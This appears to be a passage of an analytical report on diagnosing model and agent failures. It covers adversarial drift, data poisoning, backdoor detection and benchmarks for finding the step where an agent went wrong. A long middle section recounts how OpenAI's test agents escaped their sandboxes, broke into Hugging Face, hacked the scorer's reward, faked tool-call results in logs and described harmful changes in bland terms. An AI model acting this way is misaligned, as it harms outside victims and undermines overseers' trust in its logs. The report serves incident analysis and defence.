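Sethi and Kantardzic use the term "adversarial drift" for change that someone causes in order to defeat a particular model. They give three characteristics that distinguish it from other drift:

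- only the malicious cases change;
- the change depends on the deployed model, because the attacker probes it first;
- the change is always meant to make the model perform worse.

Their experiments simulated such an attacker on four datasets, including one of phishing websites and one of mouse movements by people and bots. The attacker probed the classifier, then sent only samples it expected the classifier to accept by a wide margin. MD3 missed all four attacks because the samples stayed away from the decision boundary.

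Sethi and Kantardzic then trained two models, each on half of the features. Only one answered users, and the system compared its answers with those of the other, hidden model. An attacker who probes the system learns how to fool only the visible model, so the attack makes their answers differ. This method detected all four attacks and needed correct labels for only 2.5% to 5% of the samples. On the phishing data, accuracy over the whole stream was 68.5% with MD3 and 90% to 91% with the hidden model, compared with 93.8% for a system given every correct answer.

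These results show that the idea can work, but the simulated attacker didn't adapt to the hidden model. Ordinary drift could also make the two models disagree.

If a system keeps learning after release, an attacker can also poison the data it learns from. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) describes two ways to do this. The first is to scatter individual corrupted examples, such as mislabeled ones, through the data. According to the paper, this doesn't set off a false drift alarm, but it can stop the model from learning about a real change. The second is to insert a false concept, which is a group of examples consistent enough to look like a genuine new pattern. This can set off the alarm and make the model adapt to a change that never happened.

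Korycki and Krawczyk tested the first attack by flipping 5% to 25% of the labels in 12 data streams. As the share of flipped labels rose, five standard detectors increasingly failed to pick the right moment to update the model, and in many cases the model's accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing. A detector they designed to discount suspicious examples performed much better. But they acknowledge that an example that looks adversarial today may be valid after a real drift, so a detector that discounts too much will stop the model from adapting.

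### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer tests use current detectors and models, but they still mostly measure whether software detects a change. In *Online AutoML*, Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026) directly tested whether drift alarms reveal poisoning. They trained five models to classify traffic from internet-connected devices in the IoTID20 dataset and ran the drift detector EDDM on the models' output. They then repeated the training with 40% of the labels flipped.

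| Model | Alarms, clean data | Alarms, 40% flipped | Accuracy, clean data | Accuracy, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding tree | 13 | 13 | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| Hoeffding adaptive tree | 13 | 13 | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| Adaptive random forest | 13 | 3 | 94.2% | 83.9% |
| Streaming random patches | 2 | 5 | 93.6% | 28.6% |
| Leveraging bagging | 0 | 15 | 89.8% | 19.1% |

Poisoning increased the number of alarms for two models, reduced it for one and left it unchanged for the other two. An engineer who saw 13 alarms could not tell from the count whether anyone had tampered with the data. The scores of the two tree models match those of a model that always gives the most common answer. They had little accuracy to lose on the rarer classes, so their apparent immunity doesn't show that they resist poisoning.

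Nwokoye and colleagues also checked whether alarms coincided with poisoned samples. None did when the labels were flipped. When they added random noise to 40% of the samples, one of the leveraging bagging model's 24 alarms coincided with a poisoned sample. This is hard to interpret, because about ten would have coincided if the alarms had been placed at random among the samples. The low count may reflect how they matched alarms to samples. They used one dataset and did not compare repeated runs.

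Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a KS monitor on four classifiers that score prompts as safe or unsafe. The monitor detected 86.8% of the shifts in 800 trials. The shifted prompts were mostly harmful and the reference prompts were harmless, so the trials show that the monitor can detect a surge of harmful prompts, whoever sends them. On the more varied traffic of a live service, its false alarms rose 5.4-fold unless it was recalibrated on similar traffic.

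*SpecGuard* (2026) reports a similar problem with a detector for backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger. The detector monitors the acceptance rate, which falls sharply when the trigger is present. The normal rate differs between chat, maths, coding and summarisation, so a threshold set for one kind of work can be badly wrong for another. Even on summarisation, the hardest case, the detector still separated triggered prompts from clean ones with a score of 0.874, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

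Leong's paper also tests a newer version of the second-model idea. An automated attack added text to harmful prompts until one classifier scored them as safe. A second classifier, which the attack had not targeted, flagged 37 of the 49 prompts that got past the first, and the best alternative flagged 46. But in a separate test, an attacker with full access to two related classifiers got both to score 11 of 20 prompts as safe. The samples are small and the paper has a single author, but the results suggest that a second model is much less useful once the attacker can target it too.

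### Evidence that can separate the causes

To change the odds, the retailer needs evidence that is more likely under one cause than the other. Most of this evidence is outside the bins.

**Where the data came from.** The retailer can compare the 250 extra requests with the list of accounts it imported from its rival. If almost all of the accounts are on the list, drift becomes more likely, though a patient fraudster could have taken over unused accounts at the rival before the import, or opened new ones and shopped honestly for a year. If none are on the list, the import doesn't explain the shift. Origin is also less informative when honest sources differ a lot. *GShield* (2025) describes how, in federated learning, where many organisations train one model without sharing their data, honest contributions vary so widely that malicious ones are hard to pick out.

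The retailer can check whether the accounts act together. Suppose 40 of them send their refunds to the same three bank accounts. If the retailer judges this 50% likely in a fraud and 1% likely among ordinary customers, the likelihood ratio is 50. The odds of an attack rise from 1:9 to 50:9, a probability of about 85%. A slow attacker can make the connection harder to see by using more bank accounts and spreading the requests over several months, but this costs more.

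**Requests that follow the model's boundary suggest an attack.** If the agent refunds up to $100 without asking a person, a fraudster has a reason to request $99. Honest customers have less reason to, though some may learn the limit from friends. The retailer could lower the limit to $80 without announcing it. If the extra requests soon cluster at $79, someone is probably probing. This test can miss a slow attacker who asks for $60 and rarely sends probes. In Sethi and Kantardzic's simulation, the attacker mixed its probes into older malicious samples at a rate of 5%, and accuracy barely dropped while it probed.

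**When the change began.** The retailer imported the accounts over one weekend, so any drift they caused should have started then. A shift that began two weeks earlier needs another explanation. But an attacker can make the change too gradual to have a clear start. If the shares in the table moved by one percentage point a month for ten months, comparing each month with the one before would give an index below 0.001 every time, which is less than chance alone produces. Comparing each month with a fixed reference, as Leong's monitor does, would reveal the shift, but ordinary changes would build up too.

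The agent itself may have changed, because the model provider updated the model or an engineer edited the prompt. Keeping dated records of both kinds of change, and asking the agent the same test questions every day, would help the retailer tell a change in the agent from a change in its customers. But an attacker who knows about a change can start just after it, so that the shift looks like a result of it. Korycki and Krawczyk warn that someone can inject poisoned data during a real drift, when the model is already adapting.

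The retailer shouldn't multiply all five likelihood ratios as if they were independent. Accounts that one person bought together will probably share both an origin and a payment pattern, so multiplying would count some of the evidence twice. An attacker who moves slowly collects less money each month and gives the retailer more time to notice.

### What retraining does with each cause

Retraining repairs drift only if the new data have correct labels. If the rival's customers caused the shift, the agent can learn from their requests which ones deserve a refund. If an attacker has poisoned the data, the agent learns what the attacker wants, as the leveraging bagging model did.

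Retraining can still work after an attack if the labels are correct. After Sethi and Kantardzic's system detected an attack, it requested correct labels for a sample of the new data and retrained on them, and its accuracy recovered. But if the retailer treats every undisputed refund as correct, the fraudster's 250 requests will enter the training data as examples of good decisions. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* warns that when correct labels arrive late, poisoned data may enter retraining before anyone notices.

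The drift detector may make this worse. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) shows that attackers can target the detector as well as the model, and that a company that retrains on the samples its detector ranks as most unusual may include poisoned ones.

Treating real drift as an attack is also harmful. If the retailer excludes the rival's customers from the training data, the agent will go on misjudging them. Defences can also lower accuracy if they assume an attack when there is none. Nwokoye and colleagues added deliberately corrupted samples to every update so that the models would learn to resist them. This raised the accuracy of the streaming random patches model from 5.5% to 90.6% when every label was flipped, but lowered it from 93.6% to 11.2% on clean data.

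An easier precaution is to check some of the new cases by hand before retraining. If 25 of the 250 extra requests are fraudulent, a random sample of 30 has only about a 3% chance of missing them all. If only five are fraudulent, the chance is about 52%, so a careful attacker could still get some bad examples through. The retailer should also keep the old model and compare it with the new one on past requests whose correct answers it knows. If the new model is less accurate, that would be a reason to go back to the old one. This comparison probably won't reveal a backdoor, because the new model will behave normally until the trigger appears in a request.

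## Telling error, conflict and attack apart in agents

The retailer can study only its customers' behaviour when the mix of refund requests changes, but when its own agent misbehaves, it can also study the trace of what the agent read and did before each refund. If a bad instruction caused the refunds, the trace is the best place to look for it.

### What a trace suggests, and how it can mislead

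An instruction from a source the company doesn't control suggests an attack. In the refund case, the trace might show the agent opening the forum post, restating it as company policy and calling the refund tool. A conflict is more likely if the agent had two instructions from people entitled to give them and could not follow both. If the trace shows a harmful step but no outside instruction or conflicting instructions, that suggests an error, such as a mistyped rule or a bad decision by the model.

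An outsider's instruction can appear in the trace without having caused the agent's action. For example, the agent may have read a forum post telling it to issue a refund, but refunded the customer because she threatened to leave. The instruction may also come from a source that meant no harm, such as another agent passing on its own mistake.

An attack can look like a conflict. Suppose a fraudster takes over the retention manager's account and adds an instruction to refund anyone who complains. The trace will show two clashing instructions from two authorised teams, because it records the name attached to an instruction and not who typed it. The retailer would need the login records for the manager's account to find the fraudster.

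An attack can also leave a trace that looks like an error. If the agent read the forum post last week and saved "return window suspended" to its memory, Tuesday's trace contains only the agent's own note. An investigator who reads only that trace will blame the model, because the evidence of the attack is in the session where the agent wrote the note.

All of these difficulties came up in July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face.

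### What Hugging Face saw

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reports that an autonomous system of AI agents carried out a break-in at the company from start to finish, mostly over the weekend of July 11. The agents entered through the software that processes uploaded datasets, collected credentials and moved on to several other groups of servers. Hugging Face's own AI tools helped detect the break-in and were then used to analyze a log of more than 17,000 actions and reconstruct what the agents had done.

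The company wrote of an "attacker" and reported the incident to law enforcement. This was reasonable, because a criminal gang using AI agents could have left the same log. The intruder had used stolen credentials and kept moving the channel it used to send orders to the machines it controlled, and some of its activity looked like a decoy.

The agents came from a developer's own safety testing. Hugging Face did not know which model had powered them and wrongly suggested either a commercial model that someone had tricked into ignoring its safety rules or a freely downloadable model without restrictions. Software that ranks possible causes would have made the same mistake if its list had not included an escaped test.

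The press also treated the incident as an attack. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described it on July 20 as one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack. OpenAI identified whose agents were involved the same day.

### How OpenAI found its own agents

OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. Each agent worked in a sandbox meant to isolate it from the internet and from other agents. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents could install software from an internal package server, and they found ways to use that server to leave each other messages and reach the internet.

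OpenAI describes several earlier signs of trouble in its August 26 technical report. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5, after the package server failed, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt the server. The tests resumed on July 7, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

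When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later, on July 19, OpenAI received an alert about agents breaking into its own systems, with no apparent link to Hugging Face. While investigating, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an outside account. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's package server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this exchange his favourite detail of the case.

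OpenAI could perhaps have made the connection sooner. Hugging Face's notice mentioned a swarm of short-lived sandboxes and software that seemed to be built for security research. OpenAI already had two incident records, from June 27 and July 5, about sandboxed agents misbehaving during a security test. Software could compare public notices with a company's own open and recent incidents with little effort. This would produce many false matches, but a person could dismiss most of them quickly.

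OpenAI took 23 days from the June 27 alert to recognise its part in the break-in, and 55 days from the first sighting in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. On June 27, though, the responders confirmed that the activity was real and found its source. They misjudged how serious it was, perhaps because a company's own test seems less threatening than an intruder.

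OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This would probably have stopped the June run, because the scanning was real. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, though it made this estimate when it already understood the incident.

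### What the agents were after

OpenAI attributes the break-in to reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well. The company says the agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their test problems and tried to steal them.

METR, which evaluates AI models, reached a different conclusion after studying about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

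To pass a task, an agent had to submit a "flag", a piece of data meant to prove that it had broken into the target program. By the morning of July 9, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. They hoped to find clues about the scorer in Hugging Face's private data. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how flags were obtained, so the agents could have passed with the flags they already had two days before the break-in.

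METR's account seems more convincing, since agents that can calculate the answers have less reason to steal them. However, the evidence is rough, because METR had AI agents sort the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and did not check the results in detail. Of the 100, 97 showed interest in the scorer, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or earlier records for about 30%.

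The transcripts also show that agents often knew they were breaking the rules. One agent noted that the break-in was outside its task and then gave its reasons for continuing: "task impossible, peers doing it." Another recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part. This evidence counts against the suggestion in Fortune (2026) in July that the models may not even have considered their work cheating. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, whom Fortune also quoted, may still be right that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

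### Conflicts in the instructions and between agents

The words "task impossible" point to a conflict. The instructions required each agent to break into a program using only one specified flaw. In many programs, that flaw doesn't allow a break-in, so the agent could not both succeed and follow the restriction.

OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Time may explain part of this difference, because agents can work longer on a task they cannot finish, and OpenAI found that agents allowed to work longer were more likely to join the board.

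A model's success or failure on a task does not establish whether the task can be solved as intended. METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be exploited in the intended way. If they are right, models have probably passed some of these tasks by other means.

The conflict does not fully explain the break-in, because an agent could have kept to the restriction and accepted a failing score. Training seems to have made that choice less likely. OpenAI found that the research model behind most of the break-in had sometimes earned rewards in training for tampering with systems outside its task, and that this behaviour became more common during one of the training runs. An engineer could reasonably call that an error in training. METR did not investigate the training, so this part of the explanation relies on OpenAI's account. According to The Decoder,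 METR wants investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

"Peers doing it" is harder to classify. Agents on the board sent each other requests and assignments, and METR thinks some agents may have taken these for instructions. The senders were other agents in OpenAI's tests, and METR reports no sign of an outsider planting messages. Viewed in a single agent's trace, though, the exchange looks like prompt injection, because text from an unverified source comes just before a harmful action. In METR's rough sorting, 25 of the 100 agents joined at least partly because another agent had assigned them work or because they were dividing up work. A classifier that treats every unverified instruction as an attack could have reported all 25 as victims of prompt injection.

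The agents also interfered with each other's work. One found that somebody had changed shared files it had asked the others to leave alone, and it considered whether the change was reckless or malicious. Another announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object and went ahead when nobody answered. A third posted under another agent's name by mistake and triggered an unwanted action. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically to prove who sent them.

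None of these failures needed an attacker, but several could be mistaken for an attack. The package server failed on July 4 because of the volume of agent activity. An engineer who saw only the traffic might have suspected a deliberate attempt to bring the server down.

The retailer could have similar trouble on a smaller scale if one of its agents issued refunds, another reversed suspicious ones, and the two applied different rules. The ledger could fill with refunds and reversals, while each agent's trace showed it following its own instructions. An investigator would have to compare the two traces to see the conflict.

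### False entries in the trace

An agent may also tamper with the trace. METR found clear evidence that agents had faked the results of tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it studied. In one test, an agent ran a command that should have returned one word, but the transcript shows a different one. Later versions of the technique let an agent appear to run one command while running another. METR found only small, obvious experiments, but it could not rule out subtler tampering.

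OpenAI, by contrast, says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. METR and OpenAI may mean different things by affecting a log. A log can accurately record what a tool returned even if an agent made the tool return something false.

METR found that the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer and rarely reasoned about hiding from people. This is a problem for automated diagnosis, because software that reads traces to find causes closely resembles that scorer. Such software should compare the trace with records the agent cannot change, such as the retailer's payment ledger.

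Records of agent activity are more often incomplete than faked. Most of METR's transcripts lack a small part of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' environments sometimes crashed and restarted from an earlier state. If the missing part contains a message from another agent, the agent's response to it could look like an unprompted error.

### Which label each company could justify

Each company had different records on each date, so they could reasonably have used different labels.

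| Date | Company | What it knew | Label it could justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 27 | OpenAI | Agents in its own test were scanning the network | Error |
| July 5 | OpenAI | Someone had taken control of the package server, which its agents used | Break-in, probably by its own agents |
| July 16 | Hugging Face | AI agents had stolen credentials and data; nobody knew who ran them | Attack by an unknown operator |
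| July 17 | OpenAI | Hugging Face's public notice | Attack by an outsider, with OpenAI as a possible victim |
| July 19 | OpenAI | Agents in its test had broken into its own systems | Error, with no known link to Hugging Face |
| July 20 | Both | The stolen credentials matched | Break-in by OpenAI's agents, with no known human attacker |
| August 26 | OpenAI | The agents' reasoning, their messages and their training records | Error and conflict |

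The matching credentials changed the label most, and neither company could have found the match alone. Hugging Face's log recorded what the agents had done, but not the test that had started them. OpenAI had records of the test but did not know that the agents had broken into Hugging Face. Investigators later studied the agents' reasoning, which helped explain why the agents did it.

As of July 20, Hugging Face could still call the incident an attack, because an outside system had deliberately broken into its servers, whatever the operator had intended. OpenAI treated the same actions as a failure of its own models and test, and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes them as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The companies can both be right, because Hugging Face was describing what was done to its servers and OpenAI was describing what went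 wrong in its models and test.

### Whether an attack needs a human attacker

Outside commentators use "attack" in different ways. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) calls the break-in the first publicly documented autonomous AI attack and says no human directed it. Willison's phrase "accidental attack" makes sense only if an attack is defined by what happens to the victim rather than by a person's intent to do harm.

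Defenders have good reasons not to require a human attacker before calling an incident an attack. They seldom know who is behind a break-in when they have to respond, and their first repairs are the same either way. Hugging Face had to close the flaws and replace its credentials whether the break-in came from a criminal or a test. The agents also behaved deceptively. METR found that they described harmful changes in bland terms, and that one chose a stolen credential because the account behind it looked more established.

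But the word suggests a culprit, which can misdirect the later response. Police can pursue a gang that directs agents, but arresting someone would not fix a test with impossible tasks or a training process that rewards rule-breaking. Knowing who is behind a break-in also helps defenders predict what will happen next. A human intruder who suddenly loses access would probably suspect that the victim had noticed. When some of OpenAI's agents lost access on July 13, one assumed the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover.

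The recent US guidance on control incidents covers only actions that neither the operator nor an adversarial source directed. OpenAI did not direct the break-in, so whether the guidance applies depends on whether the other agents count as an adversarial source. If they do, the definition excludes the part played by any agent that acted on another agent's assignment. It seems more sensible to treat agents from the same operator as part of the system that failed.

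A classifier could avoid having to define "attack" by reporting separately whether an outside system broke in without permission, who operated that system, whether a person intended the break-in, and why the system did it. Each answer could be "unknown". The reporting scheme by Bieringer and colleagues already makes human intent a separate question.

On July 16, Hugging Face could have answered "yes" to the first question and "unknown" to the rest. By July 20, it could have named OpenAI as the operator and reported no evidence that a person intended the break-in. By late August, it could have answered the last question by listing the agents' goal of fooling the scorer, the impossible tasks, the messages from other agents and the rewards in training. The first answer would have stayed the same, so Hugging Face would not have had to withdraw its report of a break-in.

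The retailer may face the same question if its customers send AI agents to shop for them. Suppose a customer asks her agent to return a coat, and the agent discovers that threatening to leave gets a refund after the deadline. It then makes the threat on every late return, without her knowledge. The retailer would be right to block these requests as deliberate abuse by an outside system, but it would have no grounds to accuse the customer of fraud.

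## How accurately software names the cause from logs

OpenAI learned on July 20 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, but OpenAI and METR didn't publish their explanations until five weeks later. Most tests of automated diagnosis use much smaller failures, in which an AI agent gets a task wrong and people have already identified the step where it went wrong. In the main tests, the best software identifies that step in roughly a quarter to a half of these failures.

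### Finding the step that went wrong

Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, contains 184 tasks that groups of AI agents failed. An algorithm assembled the groups for 126 tasks, and people designed them for the other 58. Human annotators read each log and marked the responsible agent and the step where it made the decisive mistake. The software's score is the share of cases in which it names the same step as the annotators.

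*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports first scores of 25.5% and 8.8% on the benchmark's two parts. The best published systems have since reached 52% and 28%. General-purpose models have also improved. In *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 scored highest of the eleven models tested on the 126 logs, at 45.2%. Repeated runs of two later models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, scored between 45.2% and 50.0%. A random guess scored 11.9%.

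Scores are lower on longer runs. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRAVERSE, a benchmark built from runs of up to 200 steps in which agents attempted software engineering, computer use and scientific data analysis. Two annotators looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third resolved disagreements. The best of six frontier models found that mistake in less than a third of the runs.

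| Test | Runs | Right step named |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, groups assembled by an algorithm | 126 | 25.5% at launch, 52% in 2026 |
| Who&When, groups designed by people | 58 | 8.8% at launch, 28% in 2026 |
| TRAVERSE, software engineering | 1,423 across all fields, including successful runs | 26.8% |
| TRAVERSE, computer use | As above | 32.3% |

A score of 32.3% is still far better than guessing. The computer-use runs that Rahman and colleagues collected average 33 steps, so a random guess would be right about 3% of the time. An engineer might start from the software's answer but should expect it to be wrong more often than right.

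### Why the agent is easier to name than the step

Suppose the retailer divides refunds among five agents. On April 9, a customer asks to return a coat that arrived 37 days earlier, on March 3, so the request is outside the return window.

| Step | Agent | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coordinator | Asks for the facts of the order |
| 2 | Records agent | Finds two orders by this customer |
| 3 | Records agent | Opens the right one, which shows delivery on March 3 |
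| 4 | Records agent | Reports delivery on March 30 |
| 5 | Policy agent | Counts 10 days and approves the refund |
| 6 | Checking agent | Confirms the approval without opening the order, though its instructions require it to |
| 7 | Payment agent | Sends the money |

An investigator who traces the wrong date to the records agent has named the right agent, even if she blames step 2 or step 3. To name the right step, she must notice that the date changes between steps 3 and 4. In a real log, thousands of words may separate the two dates.

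She also needs a definition of the decisive step. TRAVERSE defines it as the earliest wrong decision, which is step 4. Under the definition in the *Seeing the Whole Elephant* benchmark, it would be step 6, because the checking agent was responsible for catching such mistakes and could still have prevented the refund. In this case, her choice of definition also determines which agent she blames.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* compared how accurately software names the agent and the step responsible for a failure, using 220 failures from three agent systems. The best method that only read the logs named the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. When the researchers removed the agents' inputs and the description of the system, the scores fell to about 54% and 17%. In the coat example, removing the inputs could hide the order that the records agent had opened, so an investigator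 would see only a plausible date and nothing to contradict it.

The software in that test also had the correct answer to each failed task. Without the answers, the scores were 59.1% for agents and 26.1% for steps. That second condition is closer to the retailer's position, since nobody works out the correct outcome of every refund request in advance.

People also find the step harder to name than the agent. In the first round of labelling for *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, the annotators' agreement was 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), agreement was lower on longer runs, at 0.91 for customer-service runs, which averaged 29 steps, and 0.67 for coding runs, which averaged 120. Some answers that these tests count as wrong may therefore be reasonable.

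### Failures without a decisive step

Many failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif examined 596 failed runs by customer-service agents and found that only 66 (11.1%) contained an action after which the task could no longer succeed. In most of the others, the agent stopped while it could still have completed the task. For these runs, the benchmark treats the point where the agent gave up, usually near the end, as the decisive step.

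A rule that always picks the last step as the cause, without using the log, was right 67% to 96% of the time on three sets of these runs, but it did little better than guessing on failures with a confirmed decisive step.

Language models score lower on these runs because they often name a cause earlier than the labelled one. On one set, Mistral-Small matched the label in 41% of cases. When Naagarajan and Streif told it that the point of giving up counts as decisive, it matched 85%. The instruction explained the labelling convention and added no evidence about the failures. An engineer might well have found the earlier cause more useful.

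The improvement on Who&When is more convincing, because the best systems score 52% on one part and 28% on the other, while the best simple rule based on position scores 16% and 12%. A company choosing a diagnostic tool should ask how such a rule scores on the same cases.

### Naming the type of failure

Other tests measure whether software can identify the type of mistake an agent made. The best-known list of types is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) describes its 14 types, which researchers derived from more than 1,600 traces. The types fall into three groups: problems in the system's design, in communication between agents, and in checking the result. Examples include repeating a step, failing to ask for clarification and stopping too early.

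The MAST types describe symptoms better than causes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced the common types back to where each error entered the run. Each type had between 4 and 11 origins, counting both the stage of the work and the part of the system involved. Some types also appear when nothing has gone wrong. In Sebin and colleagues' study, the model Kimi-K2 repeated steps in more than 90% of its successful runs, because checking a reading twice is often sensible.

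Software is also inconsistent about the finer types. Rahman and colleagues had a Gemini model sort mistakes that people had already located, using a list of 88 types in 10 families, and compared its answers with those of a second Gemini model. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.66 for a mistake's family and only 0.30 for its exact type. It was 0.64 for whether a mistake was new or the result of an earlier one, a distinction that matters more for diagnosis. Invalid actions were the most common mistakes, but most of them resulted from earlier errors, often in reasoning or planning. An engineer who fixed invalid actions first would probably leave the original errors in place.

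TRAIL is a benchmark of 148 human-labeled traces, each of which can contain several errors. Naagarajan and Streif found that 81.1% of the 143 traces they checked had more than one error, with an average of about four. Software that finds only one error in such a trace misses the others, but it would still be scored as fully correct on a test that accepts a single answer.

### Finding faults in cloud systems

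ITBench tests AI agents on IT work, including finding the causes of outages in Kubernetes. The agents can query logs and measurements as they investigate. Sebin and colleagues analysed 310 of these investigations by three models. Mean recall was 75.5% for Gemini-3-Flash, 28.6% for Kimi-K2 and 12.4% for GPT-OSS-120B. They published these results in February 2026, so newer models may do better.

Recall is the share of the true causes that appear in the agent's answer. ITBench caps an answer at three to five items, so an agent could list five causes for an outage that had one and still score 100%. An engineer would then have to rule out the other four. Comparing the 75.5% with Who&When scores is unfair because software gets only one guess in Who&When.

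The models failed in different ways. Gemini-3-Flash often found the right signals but stopped before checking them. When a tool returned a small error, Kimi-K2 often switched from investigating the outage to debugging its own investigation scripts. GPT-OSS-120B lost its conversation history in 24% of its runs, which could leave it without a record of the alerts it was investigating. Sebin and colleagues recommend preventing agents from closing an investigation without outside evidence, such as a cleared alert.

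### Tests built from planted errors

Labeling natural failures by hand takes a long time, so researchers often plant errors instead. *Who&When Pro* (2026) contains 12,326 failed runs made this way. Its pipeline exactly replays the beginning of a successful run, then introduces an error at one step. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark keeps only the runs that the error caused to fail. The researchers therefore know which step caused each failure without needing anyone to judge.

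But planting an error can leave clues that natural failures lack. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined 311 runs with planted errors, in which an agent played a text game. In all but one run, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the planted error. Choosing the last step with any reasoning therefore identified the error 99.7% of the time, while GPT-4.1, which read the whole log, identified it 58.8% of the time.

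Software trained on such runs can learn to rely on the clue instead of learning the task. Xu and Gao trained two small models on the benchmark's labels, and both scored at least 99.7%. When the researchers added plausible reasoning after the error, the two models' scores fell by between 31 and 99 percentage points. The scores of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which were not trained on those labels, fell by at most nine points.

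Xu and Gao also compared GPT-4.1 with a simple classifier on a benchmark that mixes both kinds of failure. The classifier processes only the words of one turn at a time, so it cannot detect that a turn contradicts an earlier one.

| Method | 108 planted errors | 55 natural failures | All 163 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word classifier | 65.7% | 20.0% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% | 50.3% |

The two methods tie overall only because of the benchmark's mix of planted and natural failures. GPT-4.1 is far better on natural failures, which are the kind a company has to diagnose. The type of task may explain part of the difference, since all the coding failures in this test were planted.

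Small specialised models may still work despite these results. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a 4-billion-parameter model, on natural failures that people had labelled. It located first mistakes better than the frontier models, and it also worked on scientific tasks, which its training had not included. *AgenTracer* describes an 8-billion-parameter model whose training data included planted faults. It still beat much larger models on Who&When, where the failures are natural, so it probably learned more than the clues that planted faults leave.

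Labels on natural failures can also name the wrong cause. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes 25 failed runs in which the model provider's content filter blocked a request. The script running the experiment then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The benchmark's labels name the coordinating agent as the cause in four of these runs and another agent in the other 21. Each label had to name an agent, so software that correctly identified the script as the cause would have scored zero on these runs.

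### Failures that software dismisses

For the retailer, missing an incident is usually worse than blaming it on the wrong step. All six models that Rahman and colleagues tested were biased in judging whether a run had failed. Some flagged too many good runs as failures, and others missed real failures.

Naagarajan and Streif built a detector that uses an agent's internal activations (the numbers a model computes as it works) instead of asking a model for its opinion. It measures how far the activations are from those in successful runs. They set it to flag 10% of good runs. If 5% of all runs fail, then in 1,000 runs it catches about 32 of the 50 failures and raises 95 false alarms, so a quarter of its alerts are true. They recommend using it to decide which runs people should review first. They also warn that a company could use such a detector to quietly drop failed runs, so its alerts should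 be part of the audit record.

*Verifying the Verifiers* describes AutoTriage, which decides whether an agent failed a coding task through its own fault or because the task was defective. A defective task resembles the impossible ones in OpenAI's security test, so this is one of the few tests that come close to separating error from conflict. Human annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.929, and the best version of AutoTriage reached 0.833. That version could also run code, so it had more information than the logs provide. Weaker models blamed the task too often, which would let a company overlook real faults in its agent.

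When most alerts are harmless, software can agree with analysts on nearly all of them and still close many of the real attacks. A security team that lets software close alerts should therefore measure what share of real attacks it closes. Random spot checks can easily miss these errors. If the software closes 2,000 alerts in a month and 10 of them were real attacks, an analyst who rechecks 100 at random has about a 60% chance of finding none. The team would learn more by staging its own attacks and counting how many the software closes.

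### What a test of all four causes would need

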